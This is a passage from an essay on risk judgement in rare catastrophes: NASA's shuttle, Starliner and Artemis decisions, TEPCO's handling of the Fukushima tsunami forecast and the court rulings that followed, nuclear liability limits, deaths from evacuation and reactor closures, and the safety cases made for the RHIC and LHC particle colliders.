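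Participants who learned of earlier near misses also felt that the situation was less risky and were more likely to take the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley argue that people may do this even when the statistical risk is greater, which would be underweighting. Nobody's life depended on these choices, so the experiments can't show how large the effect would be in a real launch decision. But NASA staff made the same mistake as students, which suggests that professional experience offers little protection.

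Feeling safer after a safe flight can be reasonable, but it is a mistake to ignore how the flight survived. Suppose a seal's design is either sound or flawed, and engineers are 90% sure it is sound.

| | Sound design | Flawed design |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the shuttle returns with a damaged seal | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that the seal destroys the shuttle | 0.1% | 5% |

Before the flight, the engineers should put the risk of disaster at about 1 in 170. If the shuttle returns with a damaged seal and they record only that it returned, they should lower that estimate slightly, to about 1 in 176. If they also record the damage, they should conclude that the design is more likely flawed than sound and raise the estimate for the next flight to about 1 in 37, more than four times the original risk.

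Commercial aviation began to collect reports of near misses after a crash in 1974, when an airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential scheme in which pilots and controllers can report such events, generally without a penalty if the error was unintentional and they report it promptly. NASA runs the scheme because pilots were reluctant to report their errors to the agency that could take away their licences.

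The FAA also defined failure more strictly than the shuttle program did. According to Feynman, it counted a cracked turbine blade as a failed one. NASA began counting only blades that broke, and by that definition no shuttle engine had ever failed.

Unlike NASA, airlines make thousands of flights a day, so they collect many near misses for every crash. A space agency with a few flights a year has to learn as much as it can from each one.

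### Starliner's thrusters

NASA has repeated parts of this history with Starliner, Boeing's capsule for taking astronauts to the International Space Station. Thrusters failed on both of its uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. According to an independent report released in February 2026 and described in The Space Review's *We failed them*, investigators of those flights often stopped before they found the underlying cause, and NASA accepted the risk of more thruster trouble when it launched two astronauts in June 2024.

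Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and for a time it could not move forward. Four of them started working again, and it docked. NASA later brought the capsule home empty. On the way down another thruster failed, leaving only one to control movement in the same direction. If that one had failed too, any crew on board would have died.

Some of the staff who debated whether the astronauts should return in Starliner felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Schedule pressure was also persistent. In 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight, the planned launch date was less than six months away. NASA acknowledged that wanting two companies able to fly astronauts had influenced engineering decisions.

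After the 2019 flight, NASA declared a "high visibility close call", its term for an event that hurt nobody but could have been a serious accident. It made no such declaration during the 2024 flight, which it classified as a mishap only in February 2026. The agency's outside safety panel, quoted in SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, said that the failure to make a declaration had "weakened the institutional learning process". The panel wants prompt declarations to be mandatory. That would help, but the 2019 declaration did not lead to the thrusters being fixed.

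### Flying around the Moon without a number

Before Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022, NASA estimated a 1 in 125 chance of losing the Orion capsule. Orion returned, but the NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) reported that its heat shield had worn away in unexpected ways in more than 100 places, and called the problem a significant risk to a future crew. For Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts, NASA kept a similar shield and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere.

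NASA published no estimate of the chance of losing that crew. Wattles reports in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch* that John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, doubted whether anyone understood what such figures "mean in reality". The rocket had flown only once. Honeycutt would say only that the chance of it not performing exactly as planned was probably higher than 1 in 50 but lower than the 1 in 2 chance on its first flight.

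Honeycutt had some reason for his doubts. Cross and Vesely (2018) point out in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets have failed much more often on early flights than risk assessments predicted, because the assessments usually describe a mature rocket whose early faults have been fixed. A precise figure for Artemis II might therefore have been falsely reassuring. But NASA could have published a wide range, which would have given the public more information than no figure.

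NASA is more open about the risks of its planned Moon landings. It accepts up to a 1 in 30 chance of losing the crew over a whole mission, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*. That is more than 3,000 times the risk its managers once claimed for the shuttle. NASA's safety panel still judged the first landing, Artemis III, too dangerous as planned, because it combined too many things nobody had done before (SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*). In February 2026, NASA turned Artemis III into a test in Earth orbit and moved the landings to later flights.

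Outside experts disagreed about the risk of flying Artemis II with its heat shield. Ed Pope, a heat shield engineer, was interviewed in Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate over its controversial heat shield* and put the chance that the shield would fail at between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50. He noted that NASA was already preparing a different shield for the next mission, and that waiting for it would have delayed Artemis II further. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut, objected that NASA had not tried the new path without a crew. Another former astronaut, Danny Olivas, who had worked on NASA's review of the damage, thought the risk acceptable, and the safety panel expressed confidence in the preparations. The crew listened to the final review, where managers asked for dissenting views and heard none, while Challenger's crew had no such chance to learn about the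 seals.

The four astronauts took off on 1 April 2026 (Stahl, 2026, *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*). A safe return could do little to settle the argument, because it was likely across Pope's whole range, from an 80% chance that the shield would hold to a 98% chance. Engineers can learn more by checking whether the shield wore away where they had predicted.

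## Fukushima and the cost of nuclear accidents

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the grid. Its three running reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel kept producing heat, so emergency diesel generators had to power the cooling pumps. Then a tsunami flooded the generators, most of which stood on ground floors or in basements. The fuel in all three reactors melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings. About 160,000 people left their homes, and more than 22,600 were still living elsewhere in May 2026, according to 财新网's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

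The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the plant, had a calculation as its main warning. It had no earlier damage to examine, unlike NASA's managers, who had seen damaged seals come back from one flight after another.

### A wave of 15.7 metres

When TEPCO ordered the first reactor in 1966, it planned for the sea to rise 3.1 metres, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached in 1960. It raised that figure to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres in 2002, after the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. The method started from tsunamis in the historical record, which included none that had begun off Fukushima.

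In July 2002 a government earthquake committee took a different view. An earthquake further north had sent a huge tsunami onto the coast in 1896, and the committee thought a similar earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, where one plate of the earth's crust slides under another. It put the chance over 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6%, or roughly 1 in 500 a year, for any particular stretch, such as the one off Fukushima.

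The fullest account of the Fukushima accident's aftermath is in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning the case in which the court determined that the State* (2022), a ruling on whether residents could claim damages from the government.

- In August 2002 the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, asked TEPCO about the committee's forecast. TEPCO consulted one committee member, who had disagreed with it, and said it would study the matter using probabilities. The regulator accepted this.
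- In September 2006 the regulator told all nuclear operators to recheck their plants, including against tsunamis that were possible but extremely rare.
- Around April 2008 a TEPCO affiliate applied the committee's forecast to the plant. It calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres, on a site whose main buildings stood at 10 metres.
- In June 2008 staff presented the result to Sakae Muto, then a senior manager in the nuclear division (Asahi Asia & Japan Watch's *TEPCO knew of tsunami danger in 2008*). They estimated that a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. In July Muto decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers for more research before building anything.
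- On 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake, TEPCO showed the regulator its calculation.

TEPCO later defended the delay. Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions* reports a spokesman's explanation that the calculation was only a trial, because it used an earthquake from another part of the trench. According to TEPCO's timeline, the company had also looked for sediment from a great tsunami in 869 and found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture. These were real scientific doubts, but studying whether a danger exists does not reduce it, and the reactors kept running in the meantime.

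Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, which in 2012 called the accident man-made. It concluded that the industry had captured its regulator, which belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. It also found a "distortion of risk management at TEPCO", as quoted in IHJ (2026), a study from the International House of Japan. The commission said the company tended to treat new findings about tsunamis as a threat to its operations and its position in lawsuits, and responded with delay and lobbying. Mamoru Miura, the only Supreme Court judge to dissent in 2022, also criticised the regulator harshly. Four and a half years after ordering the recheck, it still had no final report on the plant, which he compared to having practically no organisation in charge of enforcing the law.

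### Who has paid

The government's estimate of the total cost, last raised in 2023, is ¥23.4 trillion, or about $147 billion at the exchange rate of spring 2026. Of this, ¥15.4 trillion is for compensation, decontamination and storing contaminated soil, and ¥8 trillion is for dismantling the reactors. This estimate may be too low. In 2019 the Japan Center for Economic Research, a private institute, estimated the cost at ¥35 trillion to ¥81 trillion, depending largely on how Japan disposes of the contaminated soil and water.

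TEPCO had paid ¥11.7 trillion in compensation and decontamination costs by March 2026, according to a Board of Audit report described in 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). Under Japanese law, a nuclear operator's liability for an accident has no limit and applies even if the operator was not at fault. But the law required TEPCO to hold only ¥120 billion of insurance or deposits for the site, about 1% of what it has paid. Its net assets before the accident were about ¥2.5 trillion, so the state set up a fund to keep the company in business. The fund has supplied ¥11.5 trillion of the ¥11.7 trillion.

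The state hopes to recover all ¥15.4 trillion that it has made available. In the Board's more optimistic projection, this takes until 2050. TEPCO's own levies bring in ¥5.1 trillion, and the state makes ¥4 trillion by selling its shares in TEPCO. Most of the rest comes from other nuclear utilities, which had no part in the accident and can pass the cost on to their customers. To make ¥4 trillion, the state would have to sell its shares at an average of ¥1,500 each, but their average price in the year to March 2026 was ¥615. If the price stays at that level and TEPCO's special levy stays at its latest level, recovery takes until 2065. Meanwhile, taxpayers pay the interest on the state's borrowing. At March 2026 interest rates, that would be about ¥100 billion a year.

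If its profits stayed at their level in the year to March 2026, TEPCO would need 33 years of them to pay the ¥13.8 trillion it now expects to owe in compensation. Its ordinary income, a measure of profit before exceptional items, was ¥417 billion that year, according to TEPCO's *FY2025 Financial Results* (2026). Dismantling costs turned that profit into a net loss of ¥454 billion (Jiji Press' *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss* (2026)).

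So TEPCO was judgment-proof, like the Texas drillers, even though it was one of the largest electricity companies in the world. The people near the plant bought their electricity from another company, while the plant supplied the Tokyo region.

We can roughly estimate how much this could have mattered in 2008. Suppose the sea wall would have cost ¥50 billion, or ¥2.5 billion a year at 5% interest. If the chance of a disastrous tsunami was 1 in 500 a year, shareholders with ¥2.5 trillion to lose had an expected loss of ¥5 billion a year, so the wall was worth building even for them. But suppose TEPCO's executives thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that the government committee was right. The shareholders' expected loss then falls to ¥0.5 billion a year, less than the annual cost of the wall. The expected loss to everyone, based on the ¥23.4 trillion bill, is still ¥4.7 billion a year,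 so someone who had to pay the whole bill would have built the wall despite serious doubts about the forecast.

This assumes that the forecast tsunami would have caused a meltdown and that the wall would have prevented it, and judges later questioned both assumptions. Liability rules also can't be the whole explanation. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant was subject to the same law and was closer to the earthquake, but it survived, largely because its builders had put it almost 15 metres above the sea. However, choosing a high site for a new plant is cheaper than protecting one that is already running.

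### The courts disagree

Japanese courts have considered whether anyone should have acted on the forecast in three kinds of case.

| Case | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges against three executives over 44 deaths | Acquitted in 2019, upheld in 2023, final in March 2025 | The forecast was not reliable enough to make the tsunami foreseeable |
| Residents' claims against the state | Rejected by the Supreme Court in June 2022 | The defences the state could have ordered would probably have failed |
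| Shareholders' claim against four executives | ¥13.3 trillion awarded in July 2022, overturned in June 2025 | The district court thought the forecast credible enough to require action; the high court did not |

The 44 people were elderly patients from a hospital and a nursing home who died during or after the evacuation. Newsday reports that in the final criminal ruling, the Supreme Court held that TEPCO's officials could not have predicted such a tsunami from the 2002 forecast. In 2003, the earthquake committee that issued the forecast graded its reliability C, or "slightly low".

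The Tokyo High Court used similar reasoning in the shareholders' case. It said the forecast was not "pressing data" that called for immediate measures (MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025)). *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, by the anti-nuclear group CNIC, quotes the court's view that stopping the reactors would have impeded the electricity supply and eventually raised prices.

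Miura's dissent contains the best reply. He argued that the committee gave the forecast a low grade because data were scarce, but data about rare events are always scarce. The law required operators to guard against even extremely rare disasters. He cited an international safety objective, under which severe damage to an existing reactor's core should happen no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. A risk of 1 in 500 a year is twenty times that. Even someone who gave the forecast only a one-in-ten chance of being right would have put the risk at twice the limit.

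A criminal court has reason to require more certainty than an engineer does, because it can send people to prison. That explains the acquittals better than it explains the high court's decision in the civil case. TEPCO also had an alternative to stopping the reactors. Miura thought that TEPCO could have made the generator rooms watertight much sooner than it could have built a wall, using methods already known at plants in Japan and abroad.

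The majority in the residents' case accepted that the 15.7-metre calculation was reasonable. But the real earthquake was far larger than the one in the forecast. In the calculation, water came from the south-east and reached a depth of 2.6 metres around the main buildings. The real tsunami came from the east as well and reached 5.5 metres. A wall designed from the calculation would probably not have kept it out.

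Another judge, Koichi Kusano, asked what would have happened if the forecast earthquake had come instead. He concluded that the plant would probably have escaped a meltdown even without a wall, and admitted he was horrified by how much this depended on luck. For instance, one reactor's fuel happened to be in a storage pool, and another was drawing power through its neighbour because of construction work. On this view, the state owed nothing because its inaction would have made no difference in either case.

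This may be right about cause and effect, but it would make liability a poor deterrent to neglecting rare disasters, because they seldom match the forecast. Anyone who ignores a forecast of a large flood can escape liability if an even larger one arrives.

Later courts have followed the 2022 ruling. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court dismissed 221 evacuees' claim against the state and ordered TEPCO to pay some of them about ¥90 million in total, out of the ¥2.9 billion they had sought (张 (2026), in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*). The executives could never have paid ¥13.3 trillion, so the size of that award added nothing to the deterrent.

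### A legal limit on liability

American law limits liability for nuclear accidents. In the 1950s private insurers would cover no more than $60 million per reactor, and manufacturers were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded by passing the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, and in 2024 it extended the act to 2065. The act now covers claims through successive layers of funding.

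- The owner of each site with a large reactor buys $500 million of insurance from a private pool.
- If the damage is greater, the owners of all the country's large reactors pay up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With some 95 reactors, this adds nearly $16 billion.
- Above a total of about $16.3 billion, the industry owes nothing more. Congress has promised to decide then how to compensate the remaining victims.

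An accident as costly as Fukushima would cost about nine times the limit. The limit is a subsidy because the owners don't pay for insurance against the worst accidents. Each year, the subsidy per reactor is worth roughly the probability of such an accident multiplied by the damage above the limit. A $147 billion accident would exceed the limit by about $131 billion, so the subsidy is worth $1.3 million if the chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, or $13 million if it is 1 in 10,000.

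Published estimates vary just as widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell extrapolated from insurance premiums and estimated $21.7 million per reactor each year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor. No insurer sells the missing cover, so these estimates can't be checked against a market price.

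Even a small subsidy could weaken the incentive to be careful. An owner whose reactor causes a $10 billion disaster pays about the same into the second layer as every other owner. But that owner also loses the reactor, and fear of that loss may do more for safety than fear of lawsuits. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers paid roughly $71 million to people outside the plant, while the clean-up inside cost about $1 billion.

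There is hardly any direct evidence on whether the limit makes owners less careful, because it has covered every commercial reactor in the country from the start, so there are no uncovered reactors to compare them with. The economist Catherine Hausman (2014) studied a related change in incentives. About half of American reactors passed from regulated utilities, which could often recover their costs from customers, to independent companies that lost money whenever a reactor stopped. Hausman found that safety did not get worse, and by some measures improved, although critics had feared that the new owners would neglect it. But she had to measure safety by minor events such as unplanned shutdowns and fires, and a company that avoids those because they interrupt production may still fail to prepare for a tsunami.

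Sharing the second layer also gives the owners a reason to watch one another, since each would have to help pay for another's accident. They do so through an industry body, set up after Three Mile Island, that inspects plants and compares their performance. Nobody has separated the effect of the shared bill from that of the owners' fear that one more accident would turn the public against all of them.

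Japan's experience suggests that abolishing the limit on liability would change less than one might expect. Although TEPCO's liability was unlimited, it had only limited money to pay claims. Japan required cover worth about $750 million for the site, while the American system would provide more than twenty times as much.

### Probability neglect

People may also give a nuclear accident too much weight, and Cass Sunstein is better known for warning about that mistake. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argued that when a possible outcome arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad it would be and hardly notice how unlikely it is. Governments then come under pressure to spend heavily on tiny risks.

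Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) showed this effect by asking people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer rose from $1 when the chance was 1% to $18 when it was 99%. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10. People would therefore pay more to avoid the shock than the loss when the chance was 1%, but less when it was 99%. The choices were hypothetical, though, and people may simply find it harder to put a price on pain than on money.

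Radiation arouses this kind of emotion. It is invisible, it can cause cancer decades later, and people can't choose how much they get from a damaged reactor. In work that Paul Slovic summarised in 1987, American students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous of thirty activities and technologies. Experts, who mostly went by expected deaths, ranked it twentieth. Slovic did not think the public was simply wrong, because people also cared about whether a danger was voluntary, fair or potentially catastrophic. TEPCO's conduct gives some support to the public's distrust of experts' figures.

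### The deaths from avoiding radiation

No resident's death from radiation had been reported when the Supreme Court ruled in 2022. The government has attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to radiation. But officials in Fukushima Prefecture have recognised more than 2,300 deaths from indirect effects of the disaster, such as exhaustion, interrupted medical care and suicide. Most of these deaths are connected with the nuclear evacuation, although some of the people were fleeing the earthquake or tsunami.

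The way people were moved greatly affected how many died. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues (2013) found that the death rate among residents of five nursing homes near the plant was 2.7 times as high after the evacuation as before. The increase varied widely between homes and was smallest where staff had planned the move and the residents' care along the way.

Philip Thomas and colleagues (2017) compared the cost of relocation with the years of life it saved and concluded that none of the long-term relocation was justified. They estimated that even in one of the worst-affected towns, people who stayed would have lost less than three months of life on average. In the first days, nobody knew how much radiation would escape, so evacuating healthy people for a few weeks was a reasonable precaution. There is a much stronger case against moving frail patients in a hurry or keeping whole towns empty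 for years.

Japan also shut down its other reactors, and by May 2012 none was running. Utilities burned imported gas, oil and coal instead, and electricity became more expensive. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) estimated that people responded by heating their homes less, and that the cold caused at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in cities with about a quarter of Japan's population. That figure excludes deaths from air pollution. Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato (2019) calculated that Japan and Germany could have prevented about 28,000 deaths from air pollution between 2011 and 2017 if they had cut back fossil fuels instead of nuclear power.

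Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors within months of the accident, although it has no comparable earthquakes or tsunamis. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2019) used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. Coal replaced much of the lost electricity, and by their estimate the added pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

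The lives lost are all statistical lives, and the totals depend on how many deaths the researchers attribute to a given amount of pollution. They also depend on what would have replaced the reactors, since a country that had built wind farms fast enough would have avoided most of the harm. But even if the totals were several times too high, the closures would still have caused more deaths than they could be expected to prevent. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two accidents that released large amounts of radiation, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, eight reactors would have such an accident about once in 900 years. That accident would have to kill about a million people for the closures to save as many lives as they took. Most estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident so far, are in the thousands or tens of thousands.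 Deaths are a large consideration but not the only one, since the closures also reduced nuclear waste and the risk of another mass evacuation.

### The same danger before and after

Japan gave the risk of a nuclear accident too little weight in 2008 and arguably too much after 2011. In both periods the physics was the same and most of the people in danger were strangers to the decision-makers. So an externality alone doesn't determine whether a rare harm gets too little weight or too much.

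One difference is that by 2011 people had seen the reactor buildings explode on television, whereas in 2008 there was only a figure in an engineers' presentation. The availability heuristic would produce this change, just as it would produce the rush to buy insurance after a flood. The change affected even Germans, who were 9,000 kilometres away.

The accident also changed the risk of blame. In 2008, Muto could ask for another study without defending the delay in public, because hardly anyone outside the company knew about the calculation. After the accident, any politician who let a reactor run would have been blamed if it melted down. But nobody blames a minister by name for a death from coal smoke, because doctors can't tell which patients the smoke killed.

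Before 2011 TEPCO neglected unpredictable statistical lives, as Lipsitch and colleagues would expect, but the later reactor closures put unpredictable lives ahead of predictable ones. Researchers can forecast how many people air pollution will kill each year, and governments accepted more of these deaths to avoid an accident that would probably never happen. In both cases, the public could not see the danger to the people who were neglected. If TEPCO had published its calculation in 2008, the public's dread of radiation might have forced it to protect the generators.

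## Scientists judging the dangers of their own experiments

Physicists and virologists have had less to go on when estimating whether their own experiments might kill people all over the world than TEPCO's managers, who could look up past tsunamis. Nobody has seen a particle collider destroy a planet, and nobody knows how often a virus that scientists have made more transmissible would escape and cause a pandemic. The people who understand these dangers best are often the ones who want to do the experiments, or their close colleagues.

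### Cosmic rays and the survival of the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people worried that it might make strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain a third kind of quark as well as the two kinds in ordinary atoms. A strangelet with a negative charge might pull in nearby nuclei, turn them into more strange matter, and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. The physicist Frank Wilczek said this was "not plausible", which prompted a surge of questions from journalists.

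*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) lists five unlikely conditions that would all have to hold for a collider to set off a runaway reaction. Strange matter would have to be stable, negatively charged lumps of it would have to be stable too, and the collider would have to be able to make one. The lump would then have to survive as it slowed down, and start the reaction by fusing with ordinary nuclei. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing, but if those arguments were wrong, the last two conditions would be plausible.

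According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Wilczek and three other physicists concluded in a safety report that theory "firmly excluded" a catastrophe, and that observations involving cosmic rays also ruled one out. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that constantly hit the Moon and one another, many with more energy than a collider can produce. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago, but it has survived for 4.5 billion years.

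This argument has a gap. A strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would keep moving fast, and might break up or pass through without doing harm. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out slowly enough to react. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with one another in empty space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets these collisions made, and new stars would absorb them and be destroyed. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. The group calculated that RHIC had less than a 1 in 50 million chance of rapidly destroying the Earth during its planned ten years of operation.

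The CERN group added that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, pointed out that this was wrong. There are 50 million ten-year periods in 500 million years, and if each carried a 1 in 50 million risk, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be 63%.

The Brookhaven panel had made a similar mistake. In its first draft, it wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, the panel removed the phrase, tightened its most cautious bound to 1 in 100,000, and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the government had authorised RHIC partly based on the first draft, and knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again.

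### 120 expected deaths

Kent mainly objected that 1 in 50 million is not a small risk when six billion people could die, since the expected loss is 120 deaths. He thought the government would never have approved RHIC if its radiation had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. At $9 million for each expected death, preventing that loss would be worth about $1.1 billion. Under the panel's bound of 1 in 100,000, the expected loss could be as high as 60,000 deaths.

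Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN group, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. His view is understandable because, by Kent's comparison, an American runs a similar risk of dying in a shark attack each year, and hardly anyone worries about that.

A risk can be almost entirely an externality even if it would kill the person who takes it. Unlike TEPCO's shareholders, who left the harm to others, the physicists would have died along with everyone else. But each of them had only one six-billionth of the total to lose. A physicist who cared a normal amount about her own life could sensibly ignore a 1 in 50 million chance of losing it. If she judged the experiment by that standard, she would also ignore 120 expected deaths.

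The figure of 120 is a maximum, because the cosmic-ray argument only puts an upper bound on the risk. If current theory is right, the risk is zero. Kent suggested asking whether we would go ahead if the risk were exactly as high as the bound. If we would not, the bound alone is not reassuring enough, and the case for safety has to rest on something else. The Brookhaven panel said in its revised report that the theoretical arguments were enough. Kent accepted that this might be defensible, but it was not what the public had heard.

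Nobody had agreed in advance how small the risk needed to be. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above 3 in a million. With over two billion people alive in 1945, that limit would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought that Compton had made up the figure and that the real risk was far smaller.

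Kent derived a much stricter limit from British rules on nuclear waste, which capped the annual chance of an accident that killed about five people at 1 in a million. For an accident that killed everyone, the same expected loss implies a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations would lower it to 1 in 10²². He conceded that these limits leave out the benefits of research, which might include discoveries that save many lives, and that they could prevent some worthwhile experiments. He advised agreeing on a limit before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and involving experts who have no stake in the experiment.

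Such experts can be hard to find. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that CERN might have gained from a delay to RHIC, Brookhaven's collider, which makes the CERN group's verdict that RHIC was safe more credible. But CERN was planning a similar experiment, so a finding that RHIC was dangerous would have caused trouble for CERN too.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a very low bound is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard formula from probability theory:

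P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

*X* is the catastrophe, and *A* means that the safety argument is sound. A safety report can give only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, but the public needs to know P(*X*), its overall probability.

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does.

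| | Chance of this case | Chance of catastrophe in this case | Contribution to the total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument sound | 99.9% | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |
| Argument flawed | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

The total is just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the risk in the report. Almost all of it comes from the second row, so it would hardly change if the reported risk were 1 in a trillion. But the reader's doubts would make almost no difference if the reported risk were 10%.

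Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics may be more reliable than medicine, but the CERN group's argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

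Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the general theory, in the model that applies it to a particular case, and in the calculation. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They made this mistake even though the science was mature and they had obvious reasons to be careful.

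The cosmic-ray argument had a flaw too, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. We could not have observed the Earth's destruction. Even if planets were often destroyed, anyone alive to think about it would live on one that had survived, so our own survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion a year, so in this case correcting the flaw did not reveal a real danger.

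The hardest number to estimate is therefore P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Suppose again that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a strangelet disaster would then depend on the three conditions that physicists doubt. The table treats those conditions as independent.

| Chance of each condition if the argument is flawed | Chance of all three | Overall risk | Expected deaths among six billion people |
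|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6,000 |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 6 |
| 0.1% | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion | 0.006 |

Nobody can measure which row is closest to the truth. The formula shows that a tiny number in a safety report is not enough to establish that an experiment is safe, but it doesn't show that the experiment is dangerous.

Ord and colleagues consider two further objections. The first is that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel. The second objection is that their own argument might be flawed. But suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that the report's figure of 1 in a billion is therefore the one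 to use. The remaining 10% chance that the risk is really 1 in a million still raises the overall risk to about 1 in 10 million.

### Three arguments for the Large Hadron Collider

In 2008 CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine than RHIC. This time most of the worry was about black holes. Physicists expected that any microscopic black hole would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but nobody had observed this. Two physicists had suggested using a collider to test the prediction, and critics asked how CERN could rely on a theory that still needed testing.

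Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with a series of arguments, each designed to hold if the one before it failed. Ord and colleagues summarise them.

- Several different physical theories imply that microscopic black holes would decay quickly.
- If they did not decay, cosmic rays should have been making them for billions of years. Those black holes could have left the Earth unharmed, while ones from a collider destroyed it, only if they quickly lost their electric charge. It is hard to see how they could do that without also being able to decay.
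- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow so slowly that the Earth would reach its natural end first, or grow fast enough to have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

Three arguments make a much better case than a single long calculation. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and they were fully independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in a billion. They are not fully independent, because the same two physicists developed them and some of the same physics appears in more than one. If there were a 1 in 100,000 chance of a mistake that undermined all three, it would matter far more than the 1 in a billion.

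Ord and colleagues still thought CERN should do more. They imagined a society willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the LHC. For that society, even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought CERN needed an argument for a figure that low. A physicist might reply that the chance is already lower than that, because a disaster would require several established ideas to fail in just the right way. That seems a reasonable judgement about physics, though it is not a calculation.

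Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave one of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. The theory may imply this, but the chance that he had overlooked something was vastly greater.

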